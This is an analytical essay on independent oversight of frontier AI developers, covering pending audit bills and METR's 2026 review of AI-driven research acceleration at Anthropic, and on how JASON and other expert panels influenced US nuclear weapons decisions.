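Under a pair of Illinois bills, HB 4705 and SB 3261, auditors would have checked whether companies comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer. Such an audit can be only as demanding as the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which would make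 it hard for an auditor to find a violation. It was also often unclear who had the final decision. The companies have since revised some of these policies.

The same weakness offers a way to create a duty to answer without a new law. California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to publish their safety policies, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. A company could write into its policy that a named executive will answer every outside finding within two weeks. If the executive ignored one, the company might be liable. Stelling and colleagues caution that it isn't clear what would count as a violation. Few companies are likely to make this commitment unless their customers or evaluators ask for it.

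### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any of these. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations", which would continually assess whether the largest developers' safety policies were good enough to reduce catastrophic risks. This is a harder test than whether a company follows its own policy, because a company could follow a weak policy and still fail.

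Developers would also have to publish reports on new models and notify the government of serious safety incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation per day. According to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Those powers suit emergencies and clear breaches of the law, but most adverse findings are neither. A verifier is more likely to report that a company's monitoring misses a third of what it should catch, which is worrying but doesn't justify shutting down a model immediately. A duty to answer suits such findings well. The company would have to fix the monitoring or explain why it won't, and the department could step in if the explanation was poor. The EU's scientific panel can at least use a qualified alert to bring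 this kind of problem to a regulator.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support the bill, argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent body could have discovered them or required their disclosure. They expect the bill to create a market for verification, much as company law did for financial audits. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that has campaigned for this approach, including in California. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so verifiers can change their methods as AI models change.

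The bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on AI developers, so states would find it hard to add a proper duty to answer if the final version lacked one. In September 2026 the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

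## A full example: METR's review of research speed at Anthropic

While the FRONTIER Act was in committee, Anthropic voluntarily let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. If AI helps developers build the next generation of AI much sooner, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. A safety team that expected two years to build a safeguard might have only one.

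METR published the results on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably explained most of the increase. The reviewers had excellent access, but readers had very little because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

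### Eleven weeks of access

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That gave METR nearly 140 person-days, compared with the 18 that three investigators had for the Hugging Face incident. As usual, METR received free tokens but no payment, and it used most of the tokens to analyse data.

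The assessment includes a summary, quoted by thezvi, of what the team could see. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks, and the amounts that AI agents had spent on them. It knew how much computing power Anthropic had used for training in many areas and how the efficiency of its algorithms had changed over time. It also had headcounts, records linking particular advances to individual staff, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's own surveys and forecasts. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, though the two sides had ruled out some especially sensitive ones in advance. In a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

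Two Anthropic researchers met often with METR, collected data, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have made sense of the records in eleven weeks without their help, but this meant METR relied on the company it was reviewing to find and prepare some of the evidence.

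Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the company had started the review with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. In the same post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the review was separate from the embedded arrangement, which Anthropic announced two weeks before the review ended.

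Anthropic could also remove anything from this review that wasn't already public, whereas it can demand only narrow redactions from the embedded team. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the review's findings depended significantly on that material.

### Measuring the growth rate

METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, but analysts can use a combined index to compare an old model with a new one that took harder tests. The units are arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80. Analysts can still compare the points a company's models gained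 in different years.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year (an invented figure), it would now rise by 19, which is almost two years of earlier progress in one year.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
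| METR's estimates using other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's figure when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The confidence interval is probably wide because Anthropic makes only a few important models a year, so one unusually good model can shift the trend. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that METR should have analysed the data differently. The second row gives some idea of how much that matters. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration to explain, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic was moving nearly three times as fast as before.

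The drop to 1.4 when all developers' models are included is the result that fits the main estimate least well. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison with other companies misleading. The first explanation would imply a true figure well below 1.9.

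Anthropic's own 1.7 was lower than METR's estimate because METR added data from newer models that the company hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. These included three known in the assessment as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

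The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within the margin of error, but including the unreleased models makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could make that claim. Nobody outside Anthropic could have included the unreleased models without special access.

The index concentrates on "well-specified" tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade, and METR warned that progress on "messy" tasks might be slower, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes is well-specified, while choosing which of six research projects to fund next year is messy and may matter more to a laboratory's research speed.

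METR also suspects that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make its estimate too high. In the invented example, if the index would normally have risen by 13 points a year instead of 10, then 19 points is only about 1.5 times the normal rate. But METR says its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

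The result apparently surprised METR, whose team, according to thezvi, hadn't expected substantial acceleration. That is modestly reassuring to anyone who suspects METR of reaching the conclusions its donors fear. METR had general reasons for its doubts. Advances tend to get harder to find, and progress has depended on ever more computing power, so a company that wanted to go much faster would probably have to increase something else enormously.

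### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that the extra speed didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic may well have been using more computing power every year. If it tripled its computing power every year both before and after October 2025, for example, that could explain why its models kept improving, but not why they started improving faster.

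The remaining possible causes of the acceleration include AI assistance, extra staff, better data and a run of good ideas. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The evidence included informal Slack polls of Anthropic's employees. Those using the company's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same amount.

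Suppose half the time on a research project is spent on coding and analysis, which AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half is spent waiting for experiments to finish, which AI doesn't change. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.54, of its original time, so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. The employees and METR could therefore both be right, the employees about their own work and METR about the company.

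METR has treated surveys like these consistently. When it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey on the use of AI gave little information about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The 80% figure is the hardest for readers to check. Judging by what METR could publish, it reached that figure partly by ruling out other explanations, which works only if it considered all the plausible ones. Headcounts and records of who was behind each advance are the right data for this. But most of the best evidence is missing, so readers can't tell how well those data ruled out a hiring spree or a few unusually good ideas.

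METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers, but METR saw some signs that AI's fully independent contributions would soon matter more. Together, these findings suggest that research could speed up again.

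METR wasn't confident about the bottlenecks, however, because its view of them kept changing through week eleven as it received more detailed information. That view might well have changed again in week twelve.

### What Anthropic's August report left out

METR used the same access to review the part of Anthropic's August risk report on AI doing research. One commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated this risk "low" but with less confidence than before. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models, so they could no longer measure how much the models were improving.

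METR accepted Anthropic's "low" rating for the models of July 15 but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the danger is still small.

The disagreement with Anthropic was about whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

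METR could compare this with the private version, where Anthropic was much less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

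Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, because its best guess was below two. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic left out the most useful thing it knew, which was that it might already have passed the mark. It's hard to see what competitors could have learned from "we may already have doubled our speed", so the usual reasons for secrecy don't seem to apply.

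METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This may be the most valuable finding in either document, because only someone who had read both versions could have made it. The February risk report also relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public, but in its spring review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

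Cotra went further than METR's official review. After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. She was writing about November, while the review covered the models of July 15, so both could be right even if the July models had fallen just short.

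Part of the difficulty is that "twice as fast" has at least two meanings. METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with earlier progress, while Anthropic's public statement compared its research with the same research done without AI. The two comparisons can give quite different answers.

METR's central guesses are that Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and that AI caused 80% of the increase, or 0.72. If so, the rate without AI would have been 1.18, and AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18). Progress was therefore nearly twice as fast as before, but well short of twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Both guesses are rough, and the calculation ignores any help AI gave before October 2025, which would raise the 1.6 figure. But a company could pass or fail the same threshold depending on which comparison it used, so any ruling from Anthropic should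 specify one.

### The redactions

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions but cut most of the evidence behind them, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the missing material was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

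METR acknowledged that its report was not transparent about the evidence, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal for questions this important.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed about it, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders therefore lose more from the redactions than they would if everyone who had seen the evidence agreed on what it meant, because a fresh reader might notice something those people missed.

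thezvi takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, since METR found the missing evidence more informative than what remained. But evidence that supports several interpretations could also include material that would make a sceptic more sceptical, and readers have no way to find out.

McCandlish defended the redactions on the day the assessment came out. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, acknowledging that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called the decision a tradeoff and said he thought Anthropic had made the right call, but that the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

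The roadmap argument is good for some of the evidence, such as a list of the research tasks that AI speeds up most, but weaker for estimates of how fast Anthropic's research is going. According to KSL, METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration. A competitor would learn much less from a more precise estimate of Anthropic's speed than from an explanation of how Anthropic reached that speed, although some estimates may be impossible to explain without the data behind them.

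Anthropic's two reasons also support the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed a particular passage to protect the world or to protect its profits. The company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. This gave it an unusually strong reason to keep its methods from competitors that month. It may not have wanted to hide the acceleration itself, since investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

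The roadmap argument doesn't rule out showing the full report to a few more people. thezvi wants Congress to read it, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic could instead voluntarily give the 100 pages to a second group, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and let that group publish a page on whether it agreed with METR. Competitors would learn almost nothing, and the public would no longer depend on a single organisation's judgment.

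### Anthropic's answer

McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stood against the Responsible Scaling Policy. The same report would describe new steps to strengthen the company's safety and security practices.

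This answer came faster than most that panels get, and it came from the right person, since McCandlish is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV. But it wasn't yet a decision. McCandlish mentioned "the coming weeks" without setting a deadline, neither accepted nor rejected METR's finding that the July models might have crossed the threshold, and didn't promise that Anthropic would slow down.

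Anthropic made several changes around the time of the review, but METR may not deserve credit for all of them. Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down on September 12, a month after METR's team had started work and nearly eight weeks before it published anything. Early findings could have reached him through the Anthropic researchers helping METR, but he was more likely reacting to the company's own data, which had led Anthropic to write in August that it might have doubled its research speed.

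The embedded evaluators came out of Amodei's proposal, and McCandlish is clear that METR's assessment was a separate project. METR's access wasn't an effect of the review either, because Anthropic had to agree to it before METR could find anything.

The promised analysis is harder to classify, because Anthropic had been publishing estimates of its acceleration for months and would probably have published another without METR. McCandlish presented the new safety and security steps as a response to how quickly AI was improving, and Anthropic may have planned them long before November.

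METR's influence is most likely to show in Anthropic's decision on whether its models crossed the threshold. In August Anthropic had the figures that implied 1.97 and still told the public it hadn't reached two. If it now says the July models had crossed the threshold, METR's review is the best explanation, because the company would be changing its public position on models it had already assessed. If it says only later models crossed it, those models' abilities could explain the change, and Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion without METR.

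## Tracing whether a finding changed a decision

When METR published its review, Anthropic had not yet decided on its July models, so outsiders could only guess what the review would change. Older panels are easier to judge because the decision was made long ago and some of the files are open. Four steps help show whether an older panel changed a decision.

1. Fix the decision-maker's position before the panel reported, using documents written at the time. Later memories are less reliable, since people like to remember having agreed with whatever turned out well.
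2. Date what changed, and date when the decision-maker first heard the finding. That can be weeks before the report comes out, because panels often brief officials early.
3. Look for the finding in the record of the decision, such as memos, speeches and laws. The panel's particular reasoning is better evidence than its name.
4. List whatever else was pushing the same way, and ask what the decision would have been with only those causes. A detail that nobody but the panel asked for is especially useful.

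Dates can rule out a panel's influence, since a report can't cause a decision that came before it. The other steps can only show that influence is more or less likely, so a conclusion should include a level of confidence.

### Which cases become public

The cases that anyone can test this way are an unrepresentative sample. Finkbeiner reports that half to three-quarters of JASON's studies are classified and that most of its reports disappear into secret programmes. If a panel advises an agency to drop a secret weapon, the public doesn't hear about it whether the agency follows the advice or builds the weapon anyway. Because unknown proportions of both successes and failures are missing, counting the known cases can't give a success rate.

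Sponsors prefer to discuss JASON's influence only in generalities, so much of the available detail comes from panel members, who have an obvious reason to remember the decisions that went their way. The known cases also tend to be large political fights, in which the panel was one of many possible influences on the outcome. A low-profile technical decision involving one official and one report would be much easier to trace, but it is also more likely to stay secret.

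Even unclassified findings can be hard to get. In March 2026 JASON finished a study of ageing plutonium, with a two-page summary marked "Unclassified". When the government supplied a copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) on July 15, it had blacked out the whole text under an exemption that protects advice within the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) released a readable version on August 7 but withheld the full report, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026). Anyone assessing JASON's record in July would have had to leave the study out.

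### The 1995 study and the test ban

Finkbeiner credits JASON with allowing President Clinton to sign the test ban treaty. Clinton already wanted a treaty by then. According to a former official's account published by PBS, Congress had made a comprehensive ban American policy in the autumn of 1992. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) recounts that in 1993 Clinton extended a moratorium on testing and told the Energy Department to find other ways to maintain confidence in the weapons. Reis ran the department's weapons programmes at the time.

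Officials hadn't settled whether the treaty should allow small tests. American negotiators wanted an exception for "hydronuclear" tests, which release no more nuclear energy than four pounds of TNT. The Pentagon wanted to allow tests of up to 500 tons. A modern warhead has a plutonium "primary" that sets off a larger second stage, and a little hydrogen gas boosts the primary's explosion. A 500-ton test would have shown whether the gas ignited properly.

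The Pentagon's proposal became public in June 1995, and the Energy Department, the State Department and the arms control agency all opposed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Plan to Get Further Review* (1995) reported that Clinton's national security adviser had sent the proposal back for more analysis, and that JASON had not yet submitted its study. Seven weeks later, presidential adviser Robert Bell told reporters that the relevant agencies had unanimously recommended a ban on tests of any size. We therefore mainly need to explain why the Pentagon changed its position.

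The finding directly addressed the Pentagon's case. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) concluded in *Nuclear Testing* that the United States could have high confidence in its existing weapons. They accepted that 500-ton tests could add to that confidence in the long run, but only if testing continued indefinitely. A test in 1998 would provide little evidence about a warhead rebuilt with different processes in 2015, so the rebuilt warhead would need its own test. Permanent testing at that level would turn the ban into a limit on the size of tests.

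They also thought that a very serious fault in a warhead might require a test of more than 10,000 tons, 20 times what the Pentagon was asking for. The exception might therefore have been useless in the emergency it was meant for. Nobody had made a persuasive case that hydronuclear tests would detect small changes in how the weapons performed. A permanent ban was acceptable, provided the country could withdraw if its "supreme national interest" required a test.

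The order of events fits the idea that JASON had some influence, but it fits other explanations too.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, agree to finish a test ban by 1996 |
| Mid-June | The Pentagon's 500-ton proposal becomes public |
| By July 16 | JASON's authors agree on their conclusions, and Drell then briefs senior officials |
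| August 4 | The Energy Department releases the summary |
| August 10 | France signals that it will accept a complete ban, and Clinton decides that night |
| August 11 | Clinton announces the decision |

The dates for the JASON study come from Garwin, who co-wrote it, in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (1995). The study's summary came out early because a senator had read part of it aloud, out of context, to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests* (1995) dates Clinton's decision to the night of August 10.

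Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, remembered it slightly differently. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker’s Interview*, recorded in 2001, he says two Energy Department officials phoned him in the first week of August to tell him the decision was zero. If his memory of the call was right six years later, officials had settled the matter before France spoke, and Clinton only made it formal on August 10.

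JASON's influence is hard to find in the record of the decision. Clinton's statement, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), relies on assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors and never mentions the panel. Bell said the government had concluded that the chances of negotiating a treaty with a 500-ton exception were "very remote". Clinton would instead consider withdrawing from the treaty if a critical warhead failed. JASON had recommended the same remedy, but withdrawal clauses were standard in treaties, and Bell didn't repeat JASON's argument that 500 tons might be too small to help.

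Clinton's letter to Boris Yeltsin that night, now in the Clinton Presidential Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (2026), gives only diplomatic reasons: countries without nuclear weapons would refuse to sign a treaty that let the nuclear powers keep testing, and other governments thought the four-pound exception favoured the United States. The letter doesn't mention JASON, but this is only weak evidence that the panel had no influence. A president would naturally cite the officials responsible for the weapons, and Clinton had no reason to tell Russia's president about technical advice on American warheads.

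Hecker offers the most detailed rival explanation. He says General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the three laboratory directors whether they absolutely had to test to keep the weapons safe and reliable. Hecker replied, "in all honesty, I cannot say yes to that," but said he also couldn't promise the weapons would stay reliable without tests. He believes Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the directors had said it was essential.

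Hecker also told people that a future director would find it very hard to tell the White House that he had lost confidence in a weapon. Clinton's decision included a new procedure for certifying the weapons every year, which Hecker thinks was Shalikashvili's response to that worry. The procedure doesn't appear in JASON's conclusions, so this part of the decision seems to have come from Shalikashvili and the laboratories.

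The two explanations may overlap. Drell's briefings that summer reached both military leaders and the heads of the laboratories, so the study could have affected what the directors told Shalikashvili or how he took it. Four of its authors had spent long careers at the weapons laboratories, which would have made the study hard for the Pentagon to dismiss. But Hecker dates his meeting with Shalikashvili only to the summer of 1995, so it isn't clear whether the meeting came before or after Drell's briefings. He also doesn't mention the study in his account of the meeting.

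Drell thought the study was important, and in Palevsky's *Interview with Sidney Drell* (2007) he says it "really made the case" that a ban was consistent with national security. It did make that case, but that doesn't show it caused the decision. The study could also be used to argue against the ban, as the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* did when it pointed out that even JASON thought continued small tests could add to confidence.

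Clinton would almost certainly have sought a test ban without JASON, and would probably have rejected the 500-ton exception anyway because so few countries would have accepted it. More plausibly, JASON's study helped the Pentagon give way sooner and made it easier to drop the four-pound exception, which Los Alamos still thought was important. We can be highly confident that JASON wasn't the main cause and moderately confident that it made some difference. Notes of what the generals said after Drell's briefings could change either judgment.

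JASON may have had a clearer effect on a smaller decision. In 1995 the panel suggested adjusting the boost gas to give the warheads a larger margin of performance. By 2019 the government had made or was making such changes to primaries in the stockpile. The laboratories might have thought of this without JASON, but the changes can be explained without a treaty or a French election.

### The 2006 study and the Reliable Replacement Warhead

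JASON's next finding about the stockpile mattered to Congress instead. President George W. Bush's administration wanted to build a new weapon, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and argued in part that the plutonium cores, or pits, of existing warheads were getting old. Plutonium damages itself as it decays, and scientists weren't sure how long a pit would keep working.

Congress had required an outside review in the defence act for 2004, and the government chose JASON to do it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, says it persuaded Senator Jeff Bingaman to add the requirement. JASON checked the work of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, which had combined old test data, experiments and computer simulations. In 2006 it judged that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" as far as plutonium was concerned. For the rest, it saw clear remedies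 that the laboratories were proposing or already carrying out.

The laboratories' own estimate was at least 85 years for most pits, about twice the previous official figure, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Reasons to Reject New Warheads*. That made a large difference to the timetable. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* calculates that a life of 85 years would postpone the first replacements until 2063. If pits had lasted only half as long, the oldest would have needed replacing around 2020. (The magazine attributes the 85-year figure to JASON, so it's worth going back to the original when looking for a finding in the record.)

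Congress refused to fund the new warhead. Finkbeiner writes that a JASON study "helped to doom" it, but she doesn't say which study or name a legislator whose vote it changed. An American Physical Society newsletter said in April 2007 that JASON's finding had called the need for the warhead into doubt. So people were using the finding in the debate, but they may already have opposed the warhead.

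Members of Congress could oppose it for many other reasons, including its cost, doubt that the country needed another weapon, and concern that designing one would make it harder to persuade other countries not to do the same. Democrats also won control of both houses in November 2006, the same month NNSA announced JASON's conclusion, so any change in Congress's position after that month has at least two possible causes.

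It's also hard to separate JASON's influence from that of the laboratories it was reviewing. Without JASON, Los Alamos and Livermore could still have reported that most pits would last at least 85 years. Their finding was fairly believable on its own, since laboratories that design weapons gain little from announcing that the old ones are fine. JASON's review probably made the finding harder to dispute, and the laboratories may have been more careful because they knew outsiders would check their work.

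The finding didn't change the administration's policy. In announcing it, the NNSA called plutonium ageing "but one variable" in a weapon's reliability and pointed to explosives, corrosion and undiscovered defects. In 2008 the energy and defence secretaries accepted that pits would last 85 to 100 years, but still argued that ageing added uncertainty.

JASON probably strengthened opposition to the warhead in Congress by confirming that there was time to wait. It is much less clear whether Congress would have funded the warhead without JASON's review, and the evidence supports at most low confidence that the panel changed the outcome. A committee report that cited the pits' long life as its reason for cutting the money would raise that confidence, though the laboratories would still deserve some of the credit.

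### The 2019 letter and new plutonium cores

A later JASON study shows how easily people can credit a finding with a decision that was made before it. In May 2018 the Pentagon and the NNSA announced that they would make at least 80 new pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2022). A Senate committee then asked JASON for a new study of pit ageing. The study was too big for one summer, so the NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed to start with a short letter and decide later whether they needed the rest of the study (NNSA, 2020).

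JASON finished the letter on November 23, 2019. It found no "impending issues" for the stockpile but was more cautious than in 2006. Experiments had since found examples of plutonium changing with age, and the computer models might not be valid for old pits. JASON also said the laboratories had not given research on ageing enough priority over the previous decade. It urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible", partly because rebuilding the factories and expertise would take so long that some pits would be 80 years old before anyone could replace them.

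This advice supported the production plan, and Liang reports that the government later used it to help justify the plan. But the plan was about 18 months older than JASON's letter. In 2019, Congress also set a requirement for 80 pits a year, and the NNSA's letter sending JASON's findings to the Senate is dated April 6, 2020. Some members of Congress might have heard about the findings informally before they voted. JASON's letter could have helped defend the plan against later criticism, but it very probably didn't cause the decision to resume production.

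The letter may have had more effect on research. The NNSA said it agreed with JASON and would give ageing studies a higher priority, and in 2021 it created a ten-year research plan. JASON describes the plan as a response to ageing effects that scientists began to observe after 2010, and doesn't credit its own letter. The agency also had an ageing research plan and an "enhanced program" by April 2020. JASON's complaint may well have brought the research more money or urgency, but the evidence supports only moderate confidence in that.

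Researchers can follow any effect of JASON's 2026 study from the start, because the government's position is on record before anyone has acted on the new finding. The panel now says the plutonium appears to be ageing slowly and the changes so far don't call present performance into question. It still recommends building the capacity to make pits, as an option in case problems appear. The official target is still 80 pits a year. The NNSA provisionally puts the cost of the Savannah River plant at $25 billion and hopes to finish it between late 2031 and mid-2035.

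If Congress shrinks the project, that alone won't show that JASON influenced the decision. The deputy energy secretary had already ordered a review of pit production in August 2025, seven months before JASON finished, and in February 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency's own staff doubted the timetable. If the cut followed further delays, those delays would be enough to explain it. Keeping the plant but postponing large-scale production until the results due by 2030 would more strongly suggest JASON's influence, since JASON expects those results to reduce the uncertainty about ageing.

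### The Drell panel and the short-range attack missile

In 1990 Drell chaired a different panel, on nuclear weapon safety, for the House Armed Services Committee. The other members were John Foster and Charles Townes. One weapon that worried people was the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that American bombers carried while on alert. An accident could have scattered plutonium or possibly caused a nuclear explosion.

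The government had already temporarily removed the missile from the alert bombers when the panel reported in December 1990, according to *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), so the report did not prompt the removal. The advice came from other scientists. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported on May 24 that they had unanimously recommended the removal to a Senate subcommittee, in unplanned testimony that seemed to surprise both the Energy and Defense Departments.

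The government must have taken the missiles off alert between that testimony and December. The same worries that led to this decision had also led the House committee to appoint Drell's panel. Perhaps the panel's members said something privately over the summer that helped, but the public testimony is enough to explain the decision. We can be highly confident that the panel's report did not cause it.

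The missile's removal was only temporary, so the panel might still have prevented its return. That influence could have lasted about nine months at most. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ended alert duty for all bombers to reduce tension with the Soviet Union. About 40 of the fleet of 280 were on alert at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Once they were off alert, it hardly mattered which missiles the panel thought were safe enough for alert duty.

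Later improvements in safety also have another possible explanation. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* says most of the panel's concerns had since gone away, partly because the government retired older weapons. With the Cold War over, it would probably have retired many of them anyway. The panel's proposal for a standing safety committee is a better test of its influence. The proposal was modelled on a committee in Britain, which a British minister confirmed in Hansard's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*. If officials set up such a committee after December 1990, and nobody else had proposed it, the timing and the content would both suggest that Drell's panel influenced the decision.

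### Where influence is likely to be lost

Tracing old decisions doesn't tell a sponsor how to design the next review. For that, it helps to split influence into steps and put a rough probability on each. Suppose that a weapon or an AI model has a serious fault. The figures below are invented, and each assumes that the previous steps went well:

- The panel's access reveals the fault (0.8).
- The panel recognises it as serious (0.7).
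- The report arrives in time (0.9).
- The decision-maker acts on it (0.4).

The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.20. The fault therefore leads to action only about one time in five, even though none of the four probabilities is below 0.4.

| Change to the review | Chance that the fault leads to action |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.20 |
| The report is always on time | About 0.22 |
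| Access is perfect | About 0.25 |
| The panel always recognises the fault | About 0.29 |
| The decision-maker is twice as likely to act | About 0.40 |

Perfect access adds only about five percentage points because access was already fairly good. Making any step certain divides the total by that step's old probability, so perfecting the least reliable step always raises the total most. With these figures, a sponsor with money to spend should prioritize getting an answer to the report over getting the panel into one more building. But if access were at 0.1, as it might be for a panel that sees only a company's press releases, perfect access would multiply the chance of action by ten.

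The calculation assumes that a sponsor could change one step without affecting the others. Better access may also produce a more convincing report. If perfect access raised the decision-maker's figure from 0.4 to 0.5, the result would be about 0.32 instead of 0.25. That figure could also fall if a company opened more files but resented the panel so much that it ignored the findings.

It also includes action that would have happened without the panel. If the decision-maker would have fixed the fault anyway in a quarter of the successful cases, the panel's influence is only about 0.15. The test ban shows that the share of such cases can be much larger than a quarter.

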